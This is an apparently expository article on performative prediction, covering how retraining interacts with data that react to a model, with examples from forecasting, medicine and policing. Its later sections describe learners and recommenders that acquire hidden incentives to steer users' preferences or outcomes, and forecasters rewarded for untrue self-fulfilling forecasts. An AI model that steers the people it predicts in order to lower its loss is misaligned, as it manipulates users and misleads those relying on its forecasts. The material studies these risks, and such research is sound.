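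If the learner leads instead, everyone uses the full 2 units because the slope is already fixed. The learner's best slope is 0.2, and people gain 0.4. Half the squared error, excluding unavoidable noise, is then 0.4, compared with 0.25 when the population leads. Zrnic and colleagues prove a similar result for logistic regression when only people with the unfavourable label manipulate their features. In their simulations, the advantage for both sides disappeared when people could change their features only a little or when most people already had the favourable label.

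These examples use a line with no intercept, and an intercept would let the learner cancel a shift that everyone makes. The analysis also treats the population as one player. A single loan applicant hardly affects the next refit and gains little by holding back, so the argument applies best to coordinated groups such as the drivers, or to a few large spammers. If a learner refits often and faces such a group, the map D(θ) does not correctly describe the group's behaviour, which no longer depends on the current model alone.

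### Drift from outside causes

Data also change for reasons unrelated to the model, such as seasons, new laws or a recession. *Partially Performative Prediction* describes the data in round t as a mixture:

Dₜ(θ) = (1 − αₜ)D(θ) + αₜPₜ.

Here Pₜ is a distribution that the model does not affect, and αₜ is its share. Each round has its own stable model, sₜ, and full retraining satisfies

‖θₜ₊₁ − sₜ‖ ≤ (1 − αₜ)ρ ‖θₜ − sₜ‖.

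The outside share weakens the feedback. Without it, retraining has no guarantee when ρ is 1.5, but α = ½ reduces the factor to 0.75. The drawback is that the stable model may have moved to sₜ₊₁ by the next round.

The paper therefore measures success by stability regret, the total performative risk of the deployed models minus that of each round's stable model. Suppose the performative risk changes by at most L per unit of change in the parameters, and let c be the largest value of (1 − αₜ)ρ. If c is below 1, the stability regret of full retraining after T rounds is at most

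L/(1 − c) · (‖θ₁ − s₁‖ + total movement of the stable model).

If outside conditions stop changing, the total stays bounded however long the operator continues. It can grow in proportion to T if they change a lot in every round. The stable model moves little when α is small and steady or when Pₜ changes slowly.

Gradient steps on the whole distribution have a bound of the same form but with a larger constant. When β = γ, ρ = 0.5 and there is no outside share, 1/(1 − c) is 2 for full retraining, and the corresponding factor for gradient steps is 20.

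Greedy and lazy deploy differ more. If lazy deploy collects on the order of tʳ observations in round t, its regret is at most a multiple of

Σ t^(−r/2) + total movement of the stable model.

With r above 2 the first sum stays bounded, so lazy deploy tracks a moving target about as well as full retraining. Greedy deploy has a much weaker guarantee. Its average regret is guaranteed to vanish only if the stable model's movement per round shrinks faster than 1/t. *Partially Performative Prediction* leaves open whether a better proof could remove this difference. The step sizes are probably part of the cause. Greedy deploy's steps keep shrinking, so it can barely follow changes late in the process, while lazy deploy restarts with large steps every round.

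An original calculation with the one-parameter model shows the trade-off. Suppose b is −0.5 once the outside share is included. In one case, the stable forecast rises by 0.1 minutes per round. In the other, independent random shifts with a standard deviation of 5 minutes affect the average outcome each round. The second column of figures gives the typical distance from the stable forecast's long-run average.

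| Method | Lag behind the steady drift, minutes | Error from random shifts, minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Full retraining on newest data | 0.07 | 5.8 |
| Gradient steps, η = 0.2 | 0.33 | 1.4 |
| Refitting on all data, round 100 | 4.0 | 0.35 |

Following the newest data helps when the latest change is likely to last, but hurts when the next round will probably reverse it. Refitting on all data handles random shifts best, but its lag behind a steady drift grows in proportion to the number of rounds. In the road example, old data damped the oscillation, but it would make the forecast increasingly out of date if traffic kept growing.

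A credit-scoring experiment in *Partially Performative Prediction* supports both halves of the regret bound. Some simulated applicants adapted to the model, while a second group ignored it. When the second group's features changed at random each round, they added error that refitting could not remove, and both full retraining and lazy deploy had lower regret if that group's share of the population shrank quickly. When its features stayed fixed, the group made the data more stable. Both methods then had lower regret if its share shrank slowly, and the lowest regret when the whole population ignored the model.

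*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* gives a guarantee that covers both memory and drift without restricting either. In the long run, the models produced by any no-regret method have an average loss no higher than that of the best single model on the same data. This is a weak standard when conditions change. If trips take 30 minutes in one season and 50 in the next, the best single forecast under squared loss is 40, which is off by 10 minutes in both seasons.

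### Several learners sharing one population

Traffic responds to every navigation app at once, so each app's data also depend on its competitors' forecasts. Zhang, Hou and Zhang (2026) give the example of banks in *Unified Inference Framework for Single and Multi-Player Performative Prediction*. If one bank tightens its lending criteria, more of its applicants turn to other banks, which changes those banks' data.

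According to *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, Adhyyan Narang and colleagues proved in 2023 that repeated retraining and gradient descent converge in this setting if

√(Σ ρᵢ²) < 1, where ρᵢ = εᵢβᵢ/γᵢ for learner i.

The sensitivity εᵢ describes how much learner i's data respond to all the models together. The condition follows from the contraction argument for one learner. If the whole set of models changes by a distance S, learner i's refit changes by at most ρᵢS, so the refits together change by at most S times the square root of the sum of the ρᵢ². Zhang and colleagues show that under this condition and some further assumptions, refits on large samples have approximately normal errors. Errors from earlier rounds carry over into later ones, so a confidence interval must account for them.

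More learners make the condition harder to meet. Suppose n apps forecast the same trip, and each shortens it by 0.2 minutes for every extra minute in its own forecast. Then each ρᵢ is 0.2√n, and the left side of the condition is 0.2n. With four apps, the left side is 0.8, so retraining converges. With ten, it is 2, and if all the apps refit at the same time, their shared error doubles and changes sign every round. A developer who measured only their own app's effect would find b = −0.2 and conclude that full retraining was safe.

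The timing of updates also matters. If the ten apps take turns refitting, one per round, each new forecast depends on the average of the last ten forecasts deployed. This is the same recursion as averaging ten data sets, and it converges when the total feedback coefficient is between −10 and 1. The apps could also converge while updating simultaneously if they took small gradient steps. If every app instead uses a no-regret method, the mixture of their joint past forecasts is stable with no limit on the feedback.

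Large steps can produce behavior more complicated than a regular oscillation. *Multi-agent Performative Prediction* (Piliouras and Yu, 2022) studies learners such as hedge funds that predict the same price and move it by trading. Each learner i has an influence λᵢ, and the outcome moves against the predictions. If all learners use the same model, the feedback coefficient is −L, where L is the sum of their influences. Each model is a set of nonnegative weights that sum to 1. In every round, a learner multiplies each weight by exp(−η × its gradient) and rescales the weights to sum to 1 again.

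For any fixed influences, sufficiently small learning rates provably lead to the stable model, under mild technical conditions. But for any fixed learning rate shared by all learners, a large enough L produces chaos, even with two features and a single learner. Chaos here means that there is an uncountable set of starting points such that any two of them lead to sequences that repeatedly come arbitrarily close but never stay close. The operators could not predict the models far ahead, even though the rule contains no randomness.

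In their example, the two features have variances 3 and 7. If p is the weight on the first feature, one update gives

new p = p / (p + (1 − p)exp(20η(1 + L)(p − 0.7))).

The stable weight is 0.7. With L = 14, η = 0.05 and a starting weight of 0.2, the formula gives weights of 0.998, 0.838, 0.394, 0.985, 0.472 and 0.965, with no sign of settling. Piliouras and Yu found the same irregular behaviour when the learner estimated its gradients from samples, and the squared error fluctuated along with the weights. Smaller learning rates brought the weight to 0.7.

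The slope of the formula at 0.7 is 1 − 4.2η(1 + L), and small errors shrink only if this is above −1. With L = 14, η must be below about 0.032. With η = 0.05 and learners of influence 1, at most eight learners can settle at 0.7. Adding a ninth could destabilise the other eight even if they don't change how they train.

Full retraining does no better with L = 14. The refit overshoots so far that the weight soon alternates between 0 and 1. That cycle is at least easy to recognise, whereas an operator could mistake the chaotic sequence for noisy data and collect a larger sample, which would not help.

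The proof of chaos relies on all learners starting from the same model and updating together at the same rate, which real competitors would rarely do. It shows that simultaneous, identical updates can cause chaos, but gives little evidence of how often markets with varied learners become chaotic.

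## Which model each procedure ends with

When the loss is convex, full retraining and gradient steps can stop only at the same models, which are the stable ones, meaning those that minimise the risk on the data they produce. Inside the permitted range, gradient steps stop only where ∇Risk(θ, D(θ)) = 0. This gradient treats the data as fixed, and a convex function has its minimum wherever its gradient is zero, so θ is stable. At the edge of the range, projection can hold a model in place even if the gradient is not zero, but only when no permitted direction leads downhill. By convexity, this model is stable too. Conversely, a gradient step leaves a stable model unchanged because the model already minimises the risk on its own data.

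If the loss is not convex, gradient steps can also stop at models that are not stable. In the earlier example with the loss 1 − (z − θ)² and outcomes that always equal the forecast, the gradient is zero at every forecast between 0 and 1, so gradient steps never leave their starting point, even though no forecast is stable. Full retraining moves to the end of the range farther from the starting forecast and then alternates between 0 and 1.

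### Several stable models

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give an example that resembles Merton's parable of the solvent bank. A newspaper publishes a forecast p of the chance of a bank run, and readers use it to decide whether to withdraw their money. The chance of a run then becomes

p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

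Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% come true, so all three are stable. Full retraining moves a first forecast of 59% down to 10% and a first forecast of 61% up to 90%. Small gradient steps end at the same forecasts but take longer. Neither procedure reaches 60% unless it starts there.

With one parameter, the two procedures agree in this way whenever the retraining map G is continuous and never decreases. Suppose G(θ) is above θ, and let s be the first stable model above θ. Since G never decreases, G(θ) is at most G(s), which equals s, so a refit cannot pass s. Repeated refits therefore converge to s. When the loss is half the squared error, a gradient step moves a fraction η of the way from θ to G(θ), so with η up to 1 it cannot pass s either, and repeated steps also converge to s. The same argument applies in reverse when G(θ) is below θ.

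If G decreases somewhere, a full refit can jump over the nearest stable model and land in the territory of another. Suppose that deploying θ produces an average outcome of

G(θ) = −4θ if θ is below 0, and the smaller of θ² and 2 otherwise.

The stable models are 0, 1 and 2. Starting from −0.5, full retraining jumps to 2 and stays there. Gradient steps with η = 0.1 converge to 0, halving the distance each time (−0.25, −0.125 and so on).

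The final model depends on the step size η. From −0.5, the first step lands at 2.5η − 0.5. If η is below 0.6, the model stays below 1 and ends at 0. If η is larger, it passes 1 and ends at 2. Refitting on all accumulated data also ends at 2, because the first refit uses only one round of data and so is equivalent to a full step (η = 1). An operator who chooses between these methods to save computing time might unknowingly change the long-term outcome for the population.

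The models at 0 and 2 have the same performative risk if the random variation around the average outcome is equally large at both points, so comparing their losses might not distinguish them. Suppose the outcome is the number of hours people spend on a website beyond some normal level. The forecasts would be equally accurate at either end point, but people would spend more time on the website at 2 than at 0.

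The two procedures can also end differently when each has only one possible long-run pattern. Hardt proves that if outside conditions repeat in a cycle and the feedback is weak enough, full retraining approaches a single repeating cycle of models from any starting point. Suppose a service updates its forecast θ once a season, and trips on a road take 45 − 0.5θ minutes in one season and 75 − 0.5θ in the next. The stable forecasts for the two seasons are 30 and 50. Full retraining ends up alternating between 10 and 70, with errors of 60 minutes. Gradient steps with η = 0.2 alternate between about 38 and 42, with errors of about 18 minutes. Full retraining exaggerates the seasonal change here because a higher forecast makes the next season's trips shorter.

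### Stable models and optimal models

Even a procedure that finds the only stable model may miss the one with the lowest performative risk. In the coin example with μ = ε = 0.2, the performative risk is

PR(θ) = 0.25 − 0.4θ + 0.6θ².

Full retraining and incremental updates both settle at θ = 0.25, but the expected squared error is lowest at θ = 0.333. Moving from 0.25 to 0.333 makes the prediction differ from the true chance of heads, which adds 0.004 to the error, but it lowers the variance of the coin flips from 0.1875 to 0.179.

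The stable forecast and the forecast with the lowest performative risk are the same if the forecast cannot change the variance. In the one-parameter model of travel times, the random variation around the average is the same for every forecast, so both are the forecast that equals the average outcome.

Perdomo and colleagues proved a general limit on the distance between any stable model θₛ and any performatively optimal model θₒ:

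‖θₒ − θₛ‖ ≤ 2Lε/γ,

where L is the most the loss can change per unit of change in the data. The proof evaluates the optimal model on the stable model's data. On those data, θₛ is the best fit, so strong convexity makes the risk of θₒ at least PR(θₛ) + (γ/2)‖θₒ − θₛ‖². If the data then move to those that θₒ itself produces, its risk changes by at most Lε‖θₒ − θₛ‖. Since PR(θₒ) cannot exceed PR(θₛ), the second amount must be at least as large as (γ/2)‖θₒ − θₛ‖². Dividing by the distance gives the bound.

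For the coins, γ is 2, and L is 1 if θ stays between 0 and 0.5, where the predictions are valid probabilities. The bound is then 0.2, while the actual distance is 0.083. The bound is useful when feedback is weak and the loss changes little when the data change. But L can be large, and two models with similar parameters can still differ a lot in risk if the loss is steep.

Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, show how bad a stable model can be. Their example has the outcome y = εθ and the loss

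ℓ(y; θ) = −βθy + (γ/2)θ²,

so the performative risk is (γ/2 − εβ)θ². Take β = γ = 1, ε = 0.75 and a range from −10 to 10. The performative risk is then −0.25θ², which is highest at 0, the only stable model. Full retraining multiplies θ by 0.75 each round. Starting from 10, it raises the risk from −25 to −14, then to −8, and finally to 0, the worst value available. Gradient steps make the same journey more slowly. This happens whenever ε lies between γ/(2β) and γ/β, where the standard theorems guarantee convergence. A wider range of parameters makes the loss from stability as large as one likes.

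The distance bound rules out no models here, because it allows a distance of up to 15 from the stable model and every permitted model is within 10 of it.

How much this example should worry an operator depends on a part of the loss that has no effect on training. Adding ½y² to the loss turns it into half the squared error, ½(y − θ)². Both procedures would still produce the same models, because the added term does not involve θ when the data are fixed. But the performative risk becomes 0.03θ², which makes the stable model at 0 the best one. The same sequence of models can therefore get steadily worse under one loss and steadily better under another. Miller and colleagues' loss would suit a firm that sets an advertising level θ, earns θy and pays ½θ². The example has little relevance for a service whose only goal is accurate forecasts.

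More generally, Miller and colleagues prove that the performative risk is convex up to a sensitivity of γ/(2β) if the data satisfy a condition they call mixture dominance. Roughly, any fixed model's loss on the data that an average of two models produces must be no higher than its loss on a mixture of the data that the two models produce separately. Convexity lets an operator who measures the performative risk at the deployed models search downhill without getting stuck in a local minimum that isn't the best one. For a linear model with squared-error loss, the performative risk can be convex however strong the feedback is, if outcomes shift in proportion to the parameters.

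An optimal model can exist even when no stable one does. In the earlier threshold example, the outcome is 0 if the forecast is at least ½ and 1 if it is lower, and the optimal forecast is ½.

### The gradient term that both procedures omit

The performative risk depends on θ through both the loss and the data, so its gradient has a term for each. Both procedures use only the first. For the coins, the terms are

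1.6θ − 0.4 and −0.4θ.

At the optimal model, 0.333, the two terms are 0.133 and −0.133, so they sum to zero. Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues point out that this is true of any optimal model inside the range, whereas at a stable model only the first term is zero.

A pricing example that they adapt from earlier work shows how omitting the second term can reduce revenue. Suppose a firm sells 10 − θ units at a price of θ, and its loss is minus its revenue. If demand is treated as fixed, a higher price always brings in more money, so a firm that takes gradient steps from a price of 2 keeps raising the price as long as anyone buys. It passes 5, where revenue peaks at 25, and approaches 10, where revenue is zero. Full retraining is worse because it jumps straight to the highest permitted price. In Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues' straight-line example, described earlier, gradient steps also went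 past the optimum to a stable model with a higher risk.

*How to Learn when Data Reacts to Your Model* (Izzo, Ying and Zou, 2021) introduces performative gradient descent (PerfGD), which estimates the missing term. The method assumes that the operator knows the general form of the data distribution, such as a normal distribution, but not how its mean depends on the model. It starts with ordinary gradient steps, then compares successive deployments to estimate how fast the mean changes with θ. It calculates the missing term from that slope and includes it in the next update.

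In the pricing example, an ordinary step with η = 0.1 raises the price from 2 to 2.8, and sales fall from 8 to 7.2. The slope of sales with respect to price is therefore −0.8/0.8 = −1. The first term of the gradient is −7.2, and the omitted term is minus the price times the slope, or +2.8. The full gradient is their sum, −4.4, so the next price is 3.24 instead of the 3.52 that another ordinary step would give. With further updates, the price approaches 5.

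When the model has several parameters, estimating the slopes requires at least as many earlier deployments as parameters. Because of noise, the operator also cannot make the steps arbitrarily small, which was the usual remedy for oscillation. If two successive models are almost the same, a small error in the estimated mean becomes a large error in the slope. Izzo and colleagues prove that with one parameter, a convex performative risk and some further conditions, PerfGD comes close to a point where the full gradient is zero. The remaining error depends on how accurately the operator can estimate the mean.

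In Miller and colleagues' method, the operator first fits a model of how the population responds, then minimises the performative risk that this model predicts. This uses data more efficiently than trial and error when the assumed response has the right form. Both methods need some deliberate or accidental variation in the deployed model, and therefore in what people experience.

### Steering towards predictable outcomes

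Including the omitted term is plainly better for the firm, and it also lowers the price for customers. The term is less attractive in forecasting. If a model can match the average outcome exactly, a stable model already has no systematic error under squared loss, so any further reduction in loss must come from making outcomes less variable. *Performative Power* (2022) makes this point about firms, which can lower their risk by steering a population towards more predictable behaviour.

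In the bank example, accurate forecasts of 10% and 90% both have an expected squared error of 0.09, so a forecaster who compares only these two has no reason to prefer the one under which the bank probably survives. Across all possible forecasts, the lowest expected error is 0.054, which the forecaster gets by announcing a run with certainty. That forecast is inaccurate, because the chance of a run is then 94.6%, and it is more harmful than either accurate forecast. Retraining from a forecast below 60% would have ended at 10%.

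Oesterheld and colleagues study this problem for forecasters rewarded by a proper scoring rule, which gives the highest average score to an honest report as long as the report does not affect the outcome. They prove that for every strictly proper rule, the outcome can respond to the forecast in a way that leaves the only accurate forecast without the highest expected score. If the response is drawn at random from a suitably smooth distribution, the best-scoring forecast is almost never accurate, except possibly at the edge of the range.

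With two outcomes and a quadratic rule, a forecaster whose report moves the true probability at a rate of 0.5 can gain from a report that is wrong by as much as 25 percentage points. A different rule can make the error arbitrarily small with two outcomes, but the penalty for a given error must then vary exponentially across the probability range. With three or more outcomes, no rule can make the error arbitrarily small for every response of a given strength.

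Full retraining and gradient steps avoid this reward because they hold the data fixed while they improve the forecast. Oesterheld and colleagues express this with a stop-gradient, an instruction in machine-learning software that uses a quantity's value but treats it as a constant when calculating the gradient. If S(p, q) is the expected score of the forecast p when the true probabilities are q, and f(p) gives the probabilities after people react, the objective is

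S(p, stop-gradient[f(p)]).

A gradient step follows the slope of this objective, and full retraining maximises it for the latest value of f(p). With a strictly proper rule, the stable forecasts are exactly the accurate ones. The forecast that the process reaches depends on the starting point and the update rule, not on which one has the best score.

To exclude a forecast's effect on the outcome, the operator must calculate the gradient of the score for each observed outcome and then average the gradients. A procedure that tries out forecasts, records the average score of each and moves towards the best includes that effect. Treutlein and Hudson point out in *stop gradients lead to fixed point predictions* that common reinforcement-learning methods work this second way. Two systems with the same scoring rule can therefore have different incentives.

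### When an outer loop restores the incentive

An operator can bring back the omitted term without changing the update rule, by choosing between model versions according to their performative risk. This risk can be measured after deployment as a model's average loss on the data collected while it was in use. Choosing this way favours versions that changed the data in ways that lowered their loss. Suppose a company runs many copies of the coin predictor, each with its own coins, and regularly replaces the worst performers with copies of the best. Training moves each copy towards 0.25, but the selection favours 0.333.

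Krueger, Maharaj and Leike tested this effect in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (2020). They call an incentive hidden if a learner would not learn to act on it even with unlimited capacity and training. Their outer loop was population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel. At regular intervals it replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20% and randomly alters settings such as the learning rate.

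The first test was a prediction task with two random targets, both averaging zero, so the best immediate prediction for each is zero. But predicting more than 0.5 for the second target removes all the variation from the first one in the next round, which makes the first one easy to predict. Learners trained with ordinary gradient descent kept their predictions near zero. With population-based training, learners often gave up accuracy on the second target to make the first one easier to predict.

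The second test was a prisoner's dilemma in which a learner plays against its own previous move. Defecting instead of cooperating gains 0.5 points now and loses 1 point in the next round. The learners were trained to maximize only the current reward, so they should have defected. The basic learners defected without an outer loop, but many learners cooperated under population-based training. Large populations and short intervals between selections made cooperation more common.

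Part of the explanation is that the outer loop judges learners over a longer period than the inner one. But the effect also appeared when selection followed every step, which a longer period cannot explain. Krueger and colleagues suggest that a correlation between successive actions also contributes. A learner that cooperates now probably cooperated last time, so it tends to have a high score when selection happens. They found some support for this in Q-learning, a method that estimates the value of each action from experience. It had no outer loop and ignored future rewards, yet it kept cooperating 80–90% of the time in three of five runs, so removing the outer loop does not always prevent the effect.

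A later experiment simulated news recommendation. Showing users an article increased their interest in its topic, and users who disliked what they saw visited less often. Twenty recommenders learned to predict clicks, with a selection step after every ten rounds. Across 20 trials, selection improved accuracy faster than ordinary training did, but it also changed users' interests faster and by a larger amount, and changed who used the service faster. This additional shift appeared only among recommenders with accuracy above 60%. Below that level, selection caused less shift than ordinary training. The simulation assumed that recommendations change users, so it cannot show how large the effect is on a real platform. It does show that changing the training procedure can change which behaviour is rewarded, even when the measure of accuracy stays the same.

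Krueger and colleagues also tried a remedy they call context swapping. It moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so when a learner makes its environment easier, a competitor gets the benefit. Swapping brought the undesired behaviour close to its normal level in the two simple tests, although cooperation still reached 20% in some cases with small populations and very frequent selection. It did not work well in the recommendation simulation.

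Later work measured what a recommender can gain by planning for its own influence. In the simulations of *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), a recommender trained for long-term engagement scored 7.49, while a short-sighted one scored 5.71. The long-term recommender did worse on measures of whether users' preferences had shifted in ways the researchers considered safe. The paper proposes penalizing unsafe shifts. The first experiments gave the recommender access to the true simulated users, but applying the penalty to real users would require estimating how their preferences change.

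### Ignoring influence as a safety property

Treutlein and Hudson argue that an oracle AI, a highly capable system that only makes predictions, is safer if it ignores its influence than if it optimises it. Its accurate forecasts would give people better information for their decisions, and it would not choose among possible futures to improve its score. They say the argument works best if there is only one stable forecast and it is safe, or if most stable forecasts are safe.

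That condition can fail without any incentive to steer. In the bank example, a first forecast of 61% leads both procedures to an accurate forecast of a 90% chance of a run. *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* gives another example, with two populations. In one, an event is always one percentage point more likely than the forecast, up to a limit of 99%, and in the other it is always one point less likely, down to 1%. Starting from 50%, full retraining reaches 99% in the first population and 1% in the second, each after 49 rounds. Gradient steps reach the same extremes later. This happens even though the populations differ by at most two percentage points at any given forecast and nothing in either procedure favours an extreme.

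Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, because the data that a stable model produces never contradict it. An operator who checks only how well the model fits those data would find nothing wrong with the 90% forecast.

Some influences on the data are desirable. Krueger and colleagues mention a system that warns drivers of an imminent collision, which is useful because drivers can respond and avoid the collision it predicted. They also distinguish between giving a system no incentive to change people's preferences and giving it an incentive to keep them as they are. An incentive to keep preferences as they are could make the system resist changes that people would welcome, such as those that come from hearing a good argument.

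Ignoring influence therefore helps mainly against one danger, a persistent push towards whatever makes the loss small. The forecaster that predicts a bank run with certainty shows that this danger is real even when the objective seems harmless. But the protection depends on every part of the process that selects models, including people who compare versions by their results. It also does not help to choose between predicting a 10% and a 90% chance of a bank run. Treutlein and Hudson conclude that the safest oracles would predict only things they cannot influence, which excludes many of the forecasts that people most want.

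When a forecast has influence, someone can openly choose the goal of that influence instead of leaving it to the prediction loss. Kim and Perdomo (2022), in *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity*, offer a way to separate prediction from the choice of goal. They study cases in which predictions change people's outcomes but not their features, and prove that a single predictor can efficiently encode the best decision rule for many different objectives. In the bank example, the newspaper could learn how readers respond and then choose the forecast that makes a run least likely. That forecast is about 0.7%, but the chance of a run would then be 8.1%, so the newspaper would be steering its readers towards a better outcome by telling them something untrue. With the accurate forecast of 10%, the chance of a run would be less than two percentage points higher.

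## Retraining feedback in medicine, policing, recommendation and AI assistants

Researchers can rarely observe a retraining loop directly, because nobody records what would have happened without the model. Most evidence from practical applications therefore comes from simulations, many of which start from real records. Almost all of this evidence concerns full retraining. No study in these four fields appears to have compared full retraining with gradient steps on data that change in response to the model.

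### Medicine: outcomes that the model prevents

Clinical predictions can be self-negating or self-fulfilling. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) gives an example of each. A warning that a patient will probably return to hospital can prompt care that prevents the return, while a prediction of death can lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment.

Suppose a group of patients would have a 40% risk of deteriorating without a model, and each extra point of predicted risk prompts enough care to lower the actual risk by half a point. The feedback coefficient is then −0.5. Starting from a prediction of 40%, full retraining gives successive predictions of 20%, 30% and 25%, while gradient steps with η = 0.2 give 36%, 33.2% and 31.2%. Both approach 26.7%, the actual risk for patients whose doctors see that forecast. A doctor who takes it as the risk without extra care will underestimate that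 risk by 13 points. Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2021), in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, describe the same problem, in which the old score changes outcomes through the treatment it prompts, so a new score trained on those outcomes is miscalibrated once it replaces the old one.

Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022), in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, simulated such a loop with records from hospitals in Boston and New York. In their main retraining experiment, they divided intensive-care records into ten periods and trained a model to predict death. They applied the model to the next period and changed the recorded outcome to survival for some of the patients whose deaths it had correctly predicted. Then they refitted the model with the changed records and repeated the process. They do not specify in the main text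 whether each refit used all the accumulated data or only the newest period.

Performance fell sharply even when the model prevented only 5% of the deaths it correctly predicted. After one retraining, its specificity (the share of survivors it rated as low-risk) was 0.27, compared with 0.44 without feedback. The chance that it gave a patient who died a higher risk than one who survived was 0.74 instead of 0.82. The losses levelled off after two or three retrainings. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) reports that specificity fell by 9% to 39% after one retraining in the published version of the study.

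Averaged over all retrainings, specificity fell from 0.60 to 0.48 when the model prevented 5% of the deaths it predicted, and only to 0.41 when it prevented 50%. Something else may therefore have caused much of the loss. Vaid and colleagues also assumed that 1% of the survivors whom the model rated low-risk would die because staff paid them less attention. After each update, they reset the alarm threshold so that the model still caught 90% of deaths.

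An original calculation shows how much this assumption could matter. Suppose 10% of patients die and specificity is 0.60. The model then misses deaths amounting to 1% of all patients, and neglect adds another 0.54%. If these deaths are spread evenly among the patients below the threshold, catching 90% of deaths again means moving about a third of those patients above it. Specificity then falls to about 0.4, even if the model prevents no deaths.

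Simulations based on a deployed model showed a smaller loss per update. CHARTwatch has warned staff at St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto about deteriorating patients since October 2020. Colacci, Adam and colleagues (2025), in *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, surveyed clinicians and reviewed charts for 100 consecutive alerts. The clinicians had expected the deterioration in 36 cases, agreed with the alert in 30 and disagreed in 34. The researchers used these findings to simulate retraining. Under the conditions closest to actual use, in which alerts prevented about 10% of the outcomes they predicted, each retraining reduced the model's ranking accuracy by less than 2%, but the losses accumulated.

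Even a model that is never retrained can make other models worse by changing their training data. In another experiment, Vaid and colleagues deployed a model that predicted acute kidney injury and then trained a new model to predict death. Of the 1,074 deaths in the training data, 404 were linked to kidney injury. When care based on the first model's predictions prevented half of the predicted injuries, 185 of those deaths no longer appeared in the data, and the new model's specificity was 0.54 instead of 0.63.

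### Medicine: false alarms that come true

*Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2022) simulates a self-fulfilling loop. A model wrongly rates an intensive-care patient as terminally ill, doctors switch to palliative care, and the patient dies. The prediction then looks correct in the records used to train the next model. The simulation used about 31,000 records and assumed the worst case, in which every false alarm comes true.

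The researchers refitted their models from scratch, either on all accumulated data or on a sliding window that dropped the oldest records. With accumulated data, it made no significant difference whether they updated every 500, 1,000 or 2,500 records. With the sliding window, more frequent updates did more damage. The window eventually contained only records that a model had influenced, while the accumulated data always included the original ones. Besides damping oscillation, old data therefore have the benefit here of being the only data free of the model's influence.

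When models began by raising false alarms for 20% of survivors, a neural network with four hidden layers deteriorated much faster than logistic regression because it could fit the false labels more closely. The threshold with the best initial F1 score, which balances missed deaths against false alarms, produced false alarms for 19% of survivors. A threshold that limited false alarms to 9% of survivors performed worse at first but better after several years of updates.

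*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical case in which the initial prediction is accurate. A model gives patients with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant a 9% chance of survival. The hospital offers an artificial lung only to patients with at least a 10% chance, so these patients go without it and die. The retrained model then puts their chance at 0%. Even if artificial lungs improve enough to save such patients, the data will contain no evidence of it, because no patient in this group receives one.

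### Clinical remedies and monitoring

Removing affected patients from the training data helps only partly. Vaid and colleagues tried this and also tried adding a variable marking patients whose doctors had acted on a prediction, but neither method fully restored specificity. In the simulation of false alarms, dropping every patient the model had flagged worked best on the intensive-care data. Colacci and colleagues dropped only flagged patients who stayed well, and concluded that this may help. But some of those patients would have stayed well anyway. Without them, every flagged patient left in the data has a bad outcome, which could make the next model overestimate risk.

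A more reliable method is to keep a hold-out set, a group of patients whose doctors do not see the model's scores, and to retrain only on that group. This removes the feedback from the training data. In the example with a 40% risk, full retraining would find the correct value in one round, and gradient steps would approach it gradually. However, doctors then treat some patients without potentially useful information, a problem that Chislett, Aslett and colleagues (2024) examine in *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management*. Choosing patients at random gives the least biased data but is usually done without their consent, while volunteers rarely represent all patients. The researchers argue that hold-out sets are generally necessary, because without them every patient eventually gets a less accurate score. They accept that withholding a score may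 be unjustifiable when doing so could cause serious harm.

In simple cases, the history of retraining could replace the hold-out set. The method for calculating a stable model from two refits also gives the constant *a*, the risk when the prediction is zero. If successive forecasts are 40%, 20% and 30%, *a* is 40%, which is the risk without the model. This works only if the response is linear and nothing else changes, and few hospitals could assume both.

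Randomised trials of a model already include a control group of patients whose care the model does not inform. Chen, Sjoding and Wiens (2025) show in *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention* how to reweight data from the treated group so that researchers can evaluate a model on both groups. In their experiments, using both groups led to better choices between models than using the control group alone.

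When a model prompts treatment that prevents the outcomes it predicted, ordinary monitoring can make the model look less accurate than it is. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, simulated a model whose true accuracy never changed. When the share of patients receiving treatment rose by 16 percentage points, the model appeared to catch about 40% fewer (in relative terms) of the bad outcomes than it really did, and the apparent share of correct alarms fell by about 65%. A hospital that responded by retraining would start the loop that Vaid and colleagues simulated. Ansari and colleagues corrected these figures by estimating how much the treatment lowers risk, but their method requires data on everything that affects both treatment and outcome.

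Monitoring can also miss harm. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* shows that a model can remain accurate after deployment while decisions based on it hurt patients. When false alarms feed back into the data, the model's performance can even appear to improve, because the recorded deaths match its wrong predictions.

One clinical study compared the two update procedures, but apparently without feedback. *Machine learning and clinician predictions of antibiotic resistance in Enterobacterales bloodstream infections* tested an original model, a fully retrained one and an incrementally updated one on patients from 2023. All three performed similarly because resistance rates had barely changed, leaving little for an update to correct. Each took about a minute to train. Other hospital data do change, which gives operators a reason to retrain. Williams, Sinha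 and colleagues (2026), in *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, found substantial drift in six years of emergency-department records from a hospital in Western Australia.

### Policing

A police force that patrols where it has recorded the most crime will find more crime there, because officers discover incidents only where they go. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this with an urn of red and black balls, one colour for each of two areas. Each day, the colour of the ball drawn determines where the only officer goes. The ball is then returned to the urn, and if the officer discovers a crime, another ball of the same colour is added. Each update is therefore a small addition to a growing record.

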